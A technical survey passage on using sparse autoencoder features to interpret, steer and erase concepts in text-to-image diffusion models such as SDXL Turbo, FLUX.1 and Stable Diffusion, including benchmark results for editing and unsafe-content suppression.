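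Surkov and colleagues also show pictures for the first few and last few features of each dictionary, which amount to a random sample because training started from random values. This gives a fairer impression than hand-picked examples, but they did not score the pictures, so the sample doesn't provide a success rate.

### Layers in other models

In *Revelio*, a 2025 study of what features respond to, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram report that the best layer for finding a concept depends on how specific the concept is. They passed photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, averaged the activations over all positions, and trained a separate SAE for each layer. For each of the 1,000 most active features, they took the ten photographs that activated it most and calculated the standard deviation of their class labels. A low value means the ten photographs mostly share a class.

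For cat and dog breeds, the lowest value was 8.59, in a layer partway through the U-Net's upward path. The value at the bottleneck, where the grid is smallest, was 9.48. For Caltech-101, a dataset of very different objects such as elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck was best, at 9.35, compared with 21.33 in the layer that was best for breeds. Broad shape is enough to separate an elephant from a ship, and the bottleneck represents broad shape well. Later layers responded more to textures such as grass.

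The measure is flawed because it treats class labels as numbers, so mixing up two breeds that are far apart in the list counts as a worse error than mixing up neighbours. But a small classifier trained on the same activations gave a similar result for the breeds, correctly identifying 89% of the pets from the later layer and 70% from the bottleneck.

Kim and colleagues also tested DiT, a diffusion transformer, and found the most breed-specific features in its middle blocks. In the U-Net, some features grouped photographs of animals in similar positions or poses, but the researchers found no such grouping in DiT's earlier or later blocks. They suggest that the architecture of a transformer builds in fewer assumptions about spatial arrangement than that of a convolutional network. They did not steer with any of these features, so the results can help locate features but don't show whether adding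 one would change a picture.

### Painting with a feature

Surkov and colleagues built SAEPaint, an app for painting features onto a region of an image. In one example, they painted a tiger-texture feature from the style block onto a pirate's face, and onto a cat's head and body except for the ears. A beard feature from the detail block worked both when subtracted from the pirate's chin and when added to the cat's. They applied composition-block features, such as a cartoon look or an evil appearance, to the whole grid. Users can also paint different textures onto different parts of the picture in successive edits.

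Surkov and colleagues' conference slides include further examples, such as adding greenery, adding a collar and changing an object's orientation. Their project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, has sliders for seven of the 20,480 features in the four dictionaries. These examples show that precise local edits are possible, but an arbitrarily chosen feature will probably work less well. Surkov and colleagues acknowledge that success and side effects vary with the feature and the picture, and that global changes remain difficult.

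### Measurements over many features

For larger samples, Surkov and colleagues used automatic scores. They first tested whether the pictures that activate a feature have something in common. For each feature, they took ten pictures from the 5% that activated it most and averaged the CLIP similarity between pairs. The mean was 0.70 to 0.76, depending on the block, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for individual neurons. Random pictures scored 0.57, and pictures made from the same prompt scored 0.89. The difference between features and neurons was small in the middle block, where features scored 0.70 and neurons 0.67.

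The remaining tests needed a written description of each feature. For the composition block, GPT-4o wrote each description after seeing five unrelated pictures and nine that activated the feature to increasing degrees. Its descriptions for the other three blocks were too poor to use, so these tests cover only a quarter of the features, all in the block where effects are easiest to see.

To test whether a feature could produce what its description named, they ran the model with an empty prompt and replaced the block's entire update with one feature's direction:

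$$D^{\mathrm{out}}_{ij} = D^{\mathrm{in}}_{ij} + \gamma\, K \mu_j\, d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature *j*, $\mu_j$ is the feature's average value when active, and γ is the strength, set to 1. The factor K makes up for the missing features. The resulting pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the feature's description. The pictures that activated the feature most scored 0.21 and random pictures scored 0.12, so a single feature recovered most of the difference. GPT-4o had not seen any of the empty-prompt pictures when it wrote the descriptions.

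This is good evidence that composition features encode the content named in their descriptions. But the setting is unusually favourable, because the feature is K times as strong as normal and neither the prompt nor other features in the block interfere with it. The result doesn't show whether a feature could add a collar to a dog in a busy street scene.

Under the same treatment, style features produced images that looked more like textures. These images had a similarity of 0.20 to the word "texture", compared with 0.18 for photographs of real textures. Surkov and colleagues left out the corresponding images for the detail block because they were abstract and hard to relate to anything. They think detail features need suitable content from the other blocks to have much effect.

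They also tested whether a composition feature becomes active when the prompt calls for it. For each feature, they generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to its description. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of the pictures and over more than 30% of the area in 27% of them. For random prompts, the figures were 6% and 0.1%. The 60% figure varied widely across features, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Some features with plausible descriptions must therefore be inactive in many pictures where they should be active, unless the description is wrong or the model ignored the prompt.

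### RIEBench: moving features between two pictures

RIEBench measures edits by transferring features from one picture to another. One pair of prompts describes a cute little bunny with big eyes and a cute little pig with big eyes. Surkov and colleagues generate both pictures from the same starting noise and outline the two animals with a segmentation model. They then rank the features of all four blocks in a single list by how much more active each one is inside the pig than inside the bunny, using the same contrast score as Cywiński and Deja.

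They then rerun the bunny prompt. Inside the outlines, they add the features most typical of the pig and subtract those most typical of the bunny, at the strengths these features had in the two original runs. They average each feature over the region first, so every patch in an outline receives the same vector.

The prompts come from PIEBench, an existing image-editing benchmark. The researchers considered up to 50 pairs for each of nine edit types, checked them by hand, and kept the 296 in which both pictures showed the relevant content and the outlines captured it. The scores therefore exclude cases in which the generator or the segmentation model failed.

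One baseline transfers individual neurons instead of features. The other, a dense method, transfers the block's whole average update. The evaluation measures the increase in CLIP similarity to the pig prompt and the LPIPS distance from the original bunny image. At the same distance, a larger increase in similarity is better.

| Edit | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | Neurons did best when the picture changed a lot |
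| Add object | 27 | No significant difference |
| Delete object | 43 | No significant difference; the object often reappeared elsewhere |
| Change content, such as a facial expression | 21 | Features and the dense method beat neurons |
| Change pose | 20 | No method worked well |
| Change colour | 30 | Features and the dense method beat neurons |
| Change material | 26 | Features and the dense method beat neurons |
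| Change background | 46 | No significant difference |
| Change style | 47 | Features and the dense method beat neurons |

SAE features did not clearly beat the dense method on any edit type. Their advantage is that each edit changes fewer units. The feature edits used between 40 and 640 features, while the neuron edits used 320 times as many neurons at each setting, from 12,800 to 204,800. A person could look through 40 features to see what an edit will transfer.

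Transferring the largest number of features almost guarantees agreement with the dense method. A patch can have at most 160 active features in each of four blocks, or 640 in total. Transferring 640 features reconstructs most of the update that the dense method transfers directly, apart from the reconstruction error.

Even the smallest of these edits uses 40 features, so the benchmark does not test single features. Surkov and colleagues also plot average similarity against average distance and do not count how many edits succeeded. The thousand edits by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, are a closer test of single features, but those results are also average gains rather than a success rate.

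### Deleted objects and changed poses

In one deletion task, the original picture showed a cat wearing headphones. Transferring features inside a mask outlining the headphones could remove them from the cat's head, but they might reappear elsewhere in the picture, which Surkov and colleagues call a frequent failure. A likely cause is that the prompt still included headphones and the edit affected only the region where they first appeared, so the network could draw them somewhere else. The researchers suggest choosing the features better or subtracting them across the whole picture, though subtracting them everywhere would give up some of the local control that makes masks attractive.

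Changing a pose fails because different patches need different changes, but RIEBench adds the same vector to every patch in the outline. To make a lying dog jump, for example, some patches of dog have to become background, and others have to change from back to leg. The orientation example in the slides shows that a feature can sometimes alter geometry, but neither features nor neurons nor the dense method did well on the 20 pose pairs.

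The benchmark also gives some evidence about what each block does. Most of the features selected for colour, material, background and style edits came from the style block, and most of those selected for the other edits came from the detail block. The ranking rarely selected composition features, which surprised the researchers because these had some of the strongest effects in SAEPaint.

The way RIEBench picks features may explain this. Both prompts in a pair describe nearly the same scene, and their images are generated from the same noise, so the layouts are similar and composition features differ little between them. The counts reflect which features changed their activity, but they don't measure how much each block contributed to the edit. Repeating the benchmark with one block at a time would measure that directly.

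### The same features in slower models

Surkov and colleagues ran RIEBench on images generated in four steps, so every result in the table is also evidence that features learned from single-step images transfer to four-step generation.

The evidence is weaker for SDXL base, the slower model from which Turbo was distilled. Across 100 random images, the SAEs still explained much of the variance throughout the model's 20 steps. The active features also settled quickly and then changed little between steps. These results measure only how well the existing SAEs describe the activations.

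The evidence for steering consists of pictures. One series applies seven features to two prompts, the pirate and the cat, over different ranges of steps. The researchers set the strength separately for each picture. The "evil" feature, for example, had a strength of 10 on the pirate and 5 on the cat. They did not run RIEBench on SDXL base. They suggest that the features should also work in most of the 8,700 public adaptations of SDXL. They did not test this, but it is plausible because fine-tuned copies of a model tend to stay compatible with each other.

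### A transformer with 12 billion parameters

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, applied SAEs to FLUX.1, a transformer about 14 times the size of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. They trained the SAEs using 256 × 256 pixel images generated in a single step, and focused on layer 18, about halfway through the model's parameters.

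With ordinary training, more than 99% of the features died, leaving fewer than 1,000 in use, though the SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance. This happened because a few dozen directions held most of the variance in FLUX.1's activations, and the SAEs used their features to represent those. Shabalin and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to under 30% by whitening the activations, which means rotating them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and then rescaling each coordinate to the same variance.

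The study compared the SAE with a simpler decomposition, Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), whose dictionary consists of real activations. The algorithm goes through the training data and adds any activation that the current dictionary reconstructs badly. Instead of a trained encoder, ITDA uses a search procedure to find a sparse combination of entries for each new activation. Building the dictionary takes minutes, and every entry can be traced to one patch of one image. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed the activations better than the SAE.

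Shabalin and colleagues compared how easy the features were to interpret. They showed Gemini 2.0 Flash the pictures that most activated each feature, with the active area marked in blue, and asked for a description. They then had the same model judge from individual pictures whether the description was accurate. The SAE, with 64,000 features and K = 64, scored about as well as ITDA. Individual neurons generally scored lower, though a few scored extremely high. They published these scores as histograms, without averages.

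Although ITDA entries and SAE features scored equally, the researchers noticed when looking through them that ITDA entries mostly represented general properties such as colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. A feature can be accurately described as "blue areas" and still be of little use to someone who wants to add a hat. The researchers also warn that their pipeline may favour features that represent simple properties such as colour.

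The paper's steering results are a handful of examples using SAE features. The researchers added a feature's direction within a rectangle of the picture during the first five of seven denoising steps, because steering in all seven left visible artifacts. The effect often resembled the images that activate the feature most strongly, but only if the prompt was already related to them. A feature for anime style changed pictures made from the prompt "A cartoon" but did nothing for "A person". Subtracting features sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and needed much more elaborate prompts. The paper gives no success rate for adding or subtracting features, and it doesn't compare steering with the SAE to steering with ITDA.

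Surkov and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the same layer of FLUX.1. They added the direction at layer 18 and every later layer, 39 layers in all. This worked better than adding it at layer 18 alone on seven of RIEBench's nine edit types, for both SAE features and the dense method. It also worked at strengths around 1, while the single-layer version needed strengths of up to 50. Every method still failed to delete objects or change poses. Transferring neurons from layer 18 did not noticeably increase CLIP similarity for any edit type.

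These results suggest that the anime direction may have been too weak for its effect to last through the rest of the network, because Shabalin and colleagues added it at only one layer. They think instead that a direction from a later layer has little effect unless it fits the picture that earlier layers have begun to form. Adding the anime direction at every later layer with the prompt "A person" would help to tell the two explanations apart.

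## Does it matter where and when the direction is added?

The effect of a direction depends heavily on when you add it during denoising. In Stable Diffusion, early changes can move objects, changes around the middle can alter the style, and changes near the end affect little more than texture. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) provide the main evidence in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps and trained separate SAEs, each with 5,120 features, on activations from the start, middle and end.

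### The layout comes first

To label the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used image-recognition models to name and outline the objects in them. They named a feature after an object if the feature's active area matched the object's outline closely enough. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. An IoU of 1 means the shapes are identical.

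They then used the labelled features to predict where the objects named in 5,000 new prompts would appear. At the first step, features from the U-Net's bottleneck achieved an average IoU of about 0.26. This is a rough match, and part of it could come from guessing, since objects are often large and central. Still, the model's own estimate of the finished picture contains nothing recognisable at this point.

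By the middle step, the predictions were nearly as accurate as at the end, so most of the layout had settled. The features still became more specific after that. In one picture, the area predicted for "church" covered the whole building at the middle step, but at the last step it left out the doors and windows.

SDXL Turbo's blocks differ in how much they affect composition, detail and colour, but Tinaz and colleagues could predict the layout from all three blocks they studied.

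### Objects move early, styles change midway

Tinaz and colleagues also tested whether the features control the layout as well as predict it, using two kinds of intervention at the bottleneck. In the first, they tried to force an object into one quarter of the picture by adding the directions of its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. They tested ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, and used a segmentation model to check where each object's centre was. The centre would be in the right quarter 25% of the time by chance.

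In the second, they added the direction of a single feature to every patch to make the picture look like a cartoon, a beach scene or a painting. They tested this on 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as successful if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the concept by any amount. The early and middle stages each covered 40% of the denoising process, and the final stage covered the remaining 20%.

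| Stage | Object in the requested quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style, but its table lists them in this order.)

Style edits made early in generation changed the pictures most, but they mostly produced a different scene without the requested style. Style edits made in the middle stage changed the look and left objects in place. Attempts to move objects at that stage sometimes changed what was already in the target area. In one picture, adding the book features to the top-left quarter turned a teacup there into a book, while the large book that filled most of the scene stayed in place.

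The success rates for style make the edits look more effective than they were. A change unrelated to the request might raise the similarity about half the time, so 69% is weak evidence of control. The middle stage's 93% is much stronger evidence, although the average gain was small.

Steering strength also confounds the comparison between stages. To move objects, Tinaz and colleagues used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final stage. The lower strength in the middle stage could explain some of the drop from 80% to 35%. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the middle-stage edits were strong enough to distort the pictures, and the final-stage edits did no better than chance despite being stronger.

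Tinaz and colleagues think the early stage needed such a large strength because information can bypass the bottleneck. A U-Net's skip connections carry activations from its first half straight to its second half. Classifier-free guidance also runs the network without the prompt, and the researchers changed only the run with the prompt.

Comparing stages is also difficult because each had its own SAE. The researchers chose the style features at the middle step and found counterparts for the other stages by comparing labels. The early beach feature succeeded in 58% of edits, compared with 96% for the middle one. The early feature may simply have been a worse beach feature, especially since early features tended to have more mixed labels. Adding the same direction at each stage would separate the effect of timing from the quality of the match.

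### Why a fixed direction has changing effects

Even the same direction can have different effects because the rest of the network responds to it differently at each step. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, work through the mathematics for a dictionary that covers four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. Suppose we add a small multiple α of the decoder direction $d_j$ to the output of block *b* at step *t*. The network's noise estimate then changes by approximately

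$$\Delta\epsilon \approx \alpha\, J_{b,t}\, d_j.$$

$J_{b,t}$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the block's output affect the noise estimate. It depends on the block, the step, the prompt and the picture so far. The noise estimate determines how the sampler moves the latent, so the change in that movement is approximately

$$\Delta v \approx \kappa_t\,\Delta\epsilon \approx \alpha\,\kappa_t\, J_{b,t}\, d_j,$$

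where $\kappa_t$ is a number set by the noise schedule. Although $d_j$ is constant, both $\kappa_t$ and $J_{b,t}$ can vary from step to step.

The remaining steps transform this change. Early on, the network can still build a different scene around a small shift in the latent, but a shift at the last step goes straight into the finished latent. This fits the results of Tinaz and colleagues, though the formulas apply only to small changes. At the strengths people use for visible edits, we can use them to explain why the effect can vary, but not to predict what the picture will look like.

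The features that represent a concept also change during denoising. Lei and Yao compared a concept's five strongest features at each step with its five strongest at the start. In SDXL's composition block, the average overlap fell from 0.75 to 0.49. The concept's activity gradually moved from that block towards the middle and style blocks. A feature chosen at the first step may therefore be a poor choice for the last, even when both steps use the same dictionary.

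A feature that is active late may also represent something the network settled much earlier. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded activations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 about every ten steps and used linear formulas to predict each activation from the previous one. The predictions explained 67% of the variance. They then trained an SAE on each patch's initial activation together with the parts of later activations that the formulas did not predict. Its features mostly marked when something new entered the picture.

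One experiment tested whether features can show when a change entered generation by switching the prompt partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on sequences with the predictable part removed, the five features that changed most identified the right point in 60% of cases. An SAE trained on the same sequences without that removal was right in 25%, the same as guessing. But knowing when a change entered did not clearly improve steering. At equal image distortion, the first SAE had the largest average gain, but most differences between the designs were within the margin of error.

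### Giving the SAE the denoising step

An SAE trained on activations from every step has to recognise the same feature at very different noise levels. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, address this in diffusion transformers by adjusting each activation before encoding it:

$$x_{\mathrm{mod}} = x \cdot \big(1 + \mathrm{scale}(t)\big) + \mathrm{shift}(t).$$

A small network computes the scale and shift from the step *t*. Huang and colleagues initialize it with weights from the part of the transformer that already adjusts activations in this way. The rest is a TopK SAE, so all steps share the same decoder directions.

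TIDE was trained on all 28 layers of PixArt, a text-to-image transformer. The adjustment reduced the squared reconstruction error on unseen images by 17% to 19%. It had little effect on the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations, which rose from 0.962 to 0.964 in the better of two training setups. Training on a random sixteenth of the patches from each image raised the similarity more.

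Other sparse networks can depend more on information about which denoising step the model is on. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes networks that predict a layer's output from its input through a sparse code. Removing the step information from the networks for the part of a diffusion model that handles text either doubled the error or required several times as many active features.

Huang and colleagues also replaced PixArt's activations with reconstructions and measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The original model scored 7.30, compared with 7.45 using TIDE's reconstructions and 7.93 using an ordinary SAE's. TIDE also did slightly better than the ordinary SAE on SDXL and FLUX. But in a separate test at PixArt's second-to-last layer, the ordinary SAE scored 7.34 and TIDE 7.64, so the advantage isn't consistent.

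In the same tests, the layer mattered a lot. Using TIDE's reconstructions in layer 4 raised FID to 10.49, and using them in layer 10 raised it to 8.92. When they were used in the last layer, FID was only 7.34. Errors in an early layer pass through more of the network, which may be why they do more damage.

These tests measure how well TIDE preserves the model's normal behaviour. Huang and colleagues demonstrate steering mainly through examples, such as removing a Rococo style, making a person older or changing a building's orientation, and they acknowledge that complex edits remain difficult. Adjusting the encoder's input can make a feature easier to recognise throughout denoising, but the generator can still respond differently to the feature's fixed direction at each step.

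### Steering before denoising begins

Researchers can also steer the input that guides the denoising network, rather than the activations inside it. In an early example, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) edited CLIP image embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a picture and can guide some generators. Daujotas found features in these embeddings for golden retrievers, pairs of objects and image borders. Combining several edits could transfer a subject to another picture or mix in part of a style.

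Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, apply the idea to text. For removing unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained a TopK SAE with 3,072 features and K = 32 on activations from layer 10 of the 12-layer text encoder. The user describes a concept in words, and the method encodes the phrase and adds the result to the representation of the prompt:

$$x' = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(\lambda\, z_C).$$

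Here *x* represents the prompt, $z_C$ is the SAE's code for the concept phrase and λ is the steering strength. The generator then uses the altered representation throughout denoising.

This procedure adds the whole code for a phrase. Kim and Ghadiyaram also switch off the TopK rule during steering, because they found that it discarded useful information. The code can therefore contain many more than 32 active features, which makes it harder to inspect. The SAE still seems to help, since in their example pictures, adding the phrase's original representation directly either left unsafe content behind or damaged the image.

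### Suppressing unsafe content through the prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram tested the method on I2P, a collection of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. An automatic detector found nudity in 17.8% of the original model's pictures and 0.36% of the steered model's.

The I2P result is somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers trained the SAE on the same prompts and also used them to compare layers, dictionary sizes and strengths. A harder test used four collections of adversarial prompts, written to get around safety measures, that the SAE had not seen during training. On these, the average detection rate fell from 87.1% to 4.3%. The rate was 5.8% with TraSCE, the best of the earlier methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, and 1.7% with MACE, which retrains the model. Violence was much harder to suppress. Even with the best text-encoder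 layer, a detector found it in 43.7% of the pictures on a set of 750 prompts.

Steering reduced image quality modestly. On ordinary captions, FID rose from 16.71 to 18.67, and the CLIP score for how well pictures matched their captions fell from 31.3 to 30.8. When 22 people compared pairs of safe pictures from the original and steered models, they preferred the steered picture in 44.7% of choices, the original in 44.9%, and neither in the rest. Generating an image took 3.02 seconds without steering, 3.16 with it, and 15.62 with TraSCE.

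The evidence for steering style consists of example images. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kim and Ghadiyaram trained another SAE on about 4,000 prompts covering 40 photographic styles, and used it to make a landscape more minimalist, turn it sepia or zoom in. With SDXL Turbo, they removed the leaves from a tree by adding "winter" and turned a close-up of a dog into a full-body view by adding "full shot". The winter edit also changed the design of a bench beside the tree. They report that strong steering sometimes alters objects in this way.

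### Single features in the text encoder

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 with single features from its text encoder. They kept the roughly 10% of features that responded to nouns, adjectives or adverbs, and generated four pictures with and without each one. A vision-language model then listed the differences, which gave the features labels such as "desert", "neon" and "elderly".

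Olson and colleagues measured CLIP similarity for 100 combinations of prompts and features. The original pictures had an average similarity of 0.264 to their prompts. Steering lowered this to 0.216, but the steered pictures had a similarity of 0.228 to the prompt with the feature's label added. The difference between 0.216 and 0.228 was statistically significant, which the researchers take as evidence that the features control the attributes.

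That conclusion needs a score comparing the original pictures with the longer prompt, because adding a word to the text could raise its similarity to those pictures too. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the increase came from steering. The fall from 0.264 to 0.216 is also four times as large as the increase, so the steered pictures lost a good deal of what the prompt had asked for.

Olson and colleagues found Stable Diffusion 3.5 much harder to steer. They trained an SAE on the combined output of its three text encoders, and many of the SAE's features had no clear meaning.

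### Choosing between the prompt and the picture

Steering the text usually affects the whole picture, because every patch reads from the same text vectors. The cross-attention formula makes this exact in a simple case. Suppose we add one vector *u* to every text vector $c_i$ just before a cross-attention layer reads them. All the scores for a given patch change by the same amount, which the softmax cancels, so its attention weights $a_i$ stay the same. Since these weights add up to 1, the mix of values becomes

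$$\sum_i a_i W_V(c_i + u) = \sum_i a_i W_V c_i + W_V u.$$

Every patch receives the same extra vector, $W_V u$, so in that layer, steering the text is equivalent to adding one dense direction across the whole grid. The matrix $W_V$ belongs to the denoising network, so the effect depends on how that network processes the text. Kim and Ghadiyaram's edits are less uniform because they can add a different vector at each word position and change which words a patch attends to. But the user still can't directly select a region, and the researchers suggest adding a way to do so in future work.

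Inside the denoising network, a mask can limit the edit to one object. Xu and colleagues used a mask this way at every denoising step, while Tinaz and colleagues limited their edits to one stage. Combining the two methods would let someone change the texture of a single object midway through denoising, after most of the layout has settled. Edits through the text route could also be limited to a stage, since Yeung and colleagues' experiment shows that a generator can switch to a new prompt partway through.

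Steering through the text encoder is practical when the whole picture should change, because it needs only one edit before denoising and generators that share a text encoder can share an SAE. The text-based *Concept Steerers* also did better than TIDE at removing nudity when Huang and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the I2P prompts. They found unsafe content in 0.42% of pictures with *Concept Steerers* and 0.64% with TIDE. FID was 18.59 with *Concept Steerers* and 19.72 with TIDE, compared with 16.40 for the original model.

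## Can features remove an object or a style from images?

SAE features can remove a painting style from generated pictures with almost no effect on the rest, but removing an object is harder and often ruins the picture. Researchers call this concept erasure, which means stopping a model from generating a chosen object, style or kind of content. Most of the evidence concerns Stable Diffusion 1.5 and comes from two methods, SAeUron and SAEmnesia, and from a later study in which some of SAEmnesia's developers measured the damage.

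### How SAeUron suppresses a concept

Cywiński and Deja trained one SAE for styles and another for objects, each on the cross-attention block that worked best for that purpose. Removing dogs, for example, takes four steps:

1. Generate pictures with and without dogs, and compute every feature's contrast score separately at each denoising step. Discard dead features and the 1% that are active most often, then select the few with the highest scores.
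2. During generation, encode the activation of each patch.
3. Wherever a selected feature is more active than its average, multiply its value by a negative number.
4. Decode the edited code and pass the result to the next block.

Let $z_j$ be the value of feature *j* at a patch, $\mu_j^+$ its average on dog pictures and $\mu_j$ its average over all the pictures used for scoring. The third step is then

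$$z'_j = \begin{cases}\gamma\,\mu_j^+\,z_j & \text{if } z_j > \mu_j,\\ z_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The steering strength γ ranges from −1 to −30. If a dog feature averages 0.5 on dog pictures and reaches 2 in one patch, a strength of −20 changes that 2 to −20 × 0.5 × 2 = −20, which is ten times as large with the opposite sign. Patches where the feature falls below the threshold don't change, which protects most pictures without dogs.

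### Styles come out cleanly, objects less so

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 20 objects with 50 styles. It includes a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on all these objects and styles, and classifiers that recognise them. When the target is dogs, the removal score is the share of dog prompts whose pictures the classifier no longer labels as dogs. Two retention scores measure how often the classifiers still recognise the other 19 objects and the styles. When the target is a style, the removal score covers that style, and the retention scores cover the other 49 styles and the objects.

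The table compares SAeUron with SalUn, which erases a concept by retraining the weights that matter most for it. SalUn had the second-best overall average in the comparison, after SAeUron.

| Method and target | Removed | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, styles | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| SalUn, styles | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| SAeUron, objects | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
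| SalUn, objects | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

To remove a style, SAeUron needed only one feature at each denoising step, with the same strength, −1, for all 50 styles. To remove objects, Cywiński and Deja had to tune the number of features and the strength for each object.

SAeUron's results differ widely between objects, which the averages don't show. After SAeUron was used to remove humans, the classifier still recognised them in 91.4% of pictures. The figure was 73.0% for statues and 67.2% for trees, but zero for frogs, jellyfish and sandwiches.

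The method had particular trouble separating similar animals. After it removed cats, the classifier recognised none of the dogs and only 3% of the rabbits. Average recognition of the 19 objects that should have survived was still 87.5%, because the other 17 were mostly unaffected. Cywiński and Deja traced much of the overlap between cats and dogs to one feature related to the animals' heads. Their score selected this feature for both cats and dogs during the first ten denoising steps.

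SAeUron also depends on the target having a recognisable appearance. On the I2P prompts, a detector found 18 exposed body parts in SAeUron's pictures and 743 in the original model's. But a different detector, which covered all inappropriate content, including hate, harassment and violence, flagged 44.6% of SAeUron's pictures and 46.9% of the original model's. Cywiński and Deja think this is because their features represent visible things such as ears and whiskers, so there is no small set of features to suppress for an abstract idea. Suppression through the text encoder also worked much less well on violence than on nudity.

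### Setting the features to zero is not enough

SAeUron uses negative multipliers because setting features to zero removes their contribution but usually leaves the object in the picture. Cywiński and Deja tested different settings on cats, dogs and towers. When they set the selected features to zero wherever these were above average, the object disappeared from at most 8.7% of pictures, even with 20 or more features. With 30 features and a multiplier of −20, it disappeared from 97.0%.

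So the generator can still draw a cat when the 30 features most specific to cats are inactive at this block. The SAE's other features probably still carry some of the information, and other cross-attention layers receive the word "cat" directly from the prompt.

The results also depend on the exact strength. With 30 features, changing the strength from −20 to −15 or −25 reduced removal from 97.0% to about 80%. Cywiński and Deja still consider the method robust because many combinations worked about equally well.

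### Tying each concept to one feature

An SAE trained without labels often spreads a concept over several features, which is called feature splitting. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) uses labels to concentrate each concept in a single feature. This requires no extra labelling, because the prompts used to generate the training pictures already name the object and the style.

They start from an ordinary trained SAE and assign each concept to the feature with the highest contrast score. They then continue training with an additional loss. For a picture that contains concept *c*, this loss is

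$$-\log \sigma(v_c),$$

where $v_c$ is the assigned feature's score before the TopK rule and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives a loss of 0.69 and a score of 3 gives 0.05, so training pushes the assigned feature to respond strongly. A second term discourages object features from varying together with style features, and a third keeps activity low overall. The balance matters: when the researchers gave the first term too much weight, the model produced only white pictures.

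Training concentrated the concepts in individual features. For flowers, the highest contrast score of any feature rose from 0.017 to 0.040. At most of the denoising steps, a simple classifier could identify the 20 objects about as well from the assigned feature alone as from the whole code. SAEmnesia also needed weaker suppression than SAeUron, with an average strength of −6.6 compared with −21.3. Since there is only one feature to suppress, tuning requires trying seven strengths instead of 210 combinations of strength and feature count.

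How much this improves object removal depends on which results for SAeUron one uses. Cassano and colleagues ran the released model and code again and got quite different numbers from the original paper:

| Object removal | Removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, original paper | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| SAeUron, second run | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% |
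| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 91.5% |

SAEmnesia's average is 9.2 points higher than SAeUron's in the second run but only 1.6 points higher than SAeUron's original result. SAeUron removed more objects in the second run than in the original and preserved less of everything else, as expected from stronger settings. Compared with SAeUron's original results, SAEmnesia removes objects more often but preserves other objects and styles less well.

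The labels did not separate cats from dogs either. The same feature was the most active one for both animals at ten denoising steps, the same number as in SAeUron. This can happen because the loss rewards the dog feature for responding to dogs but doesn't directly penalise it for responding to cats, and the term that separates concepts applies only between objects and styles. A version trained from scratch had this overlap at only three steps, but its average score was slightly lower.

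Removing several objects together exposes the same weakness. When SAEmnesia suppressed nine objects at once, it removed 92.4% of them, compared with 64% for SAeUron, but the average of its two retention scores was only 60.9%. Cassano and colleagues, who assigned features to 70 concepts, also doubt that using one feature per concept would still work with tens of thousands of concepts.

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) presents SAEParate, which lets each concept keep many features but trains the SAE so that different concepts produce clearly different patterns of activity.

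### What suppression does to the activations

In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues examined four SAEs used to remove objects: SAeUron, SAEmnesia, G-SAE, and the SAE that Surkov and colleagues had trained on SDXL Turbo's style block. Cassano's team adapted G-SAE, a supervised design from work on language models, to Stable Diffusion.

They generated a picture of each UnlearnCanvas object with and without suppression, and recorded the activations of the patches where the SAE detected the object. They measured how many of the individual numbers in the suppressed activations fell outside the range of the original ones, and did the same for the lengths of the activation vectors. The first two result columns below are for each method's median strength.

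| SAE | Numbers out of range | Lengths out of range | Pictures with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Most of the original activations had a length around 100, while some suppressed ones reached 1,000. An activation can have an abnormal length even if most of its numbers are within the normal range, because small shifts in many of them add up. This would explain why G-SAE had the fewest numbers out of range but almost no vectors of normal length.

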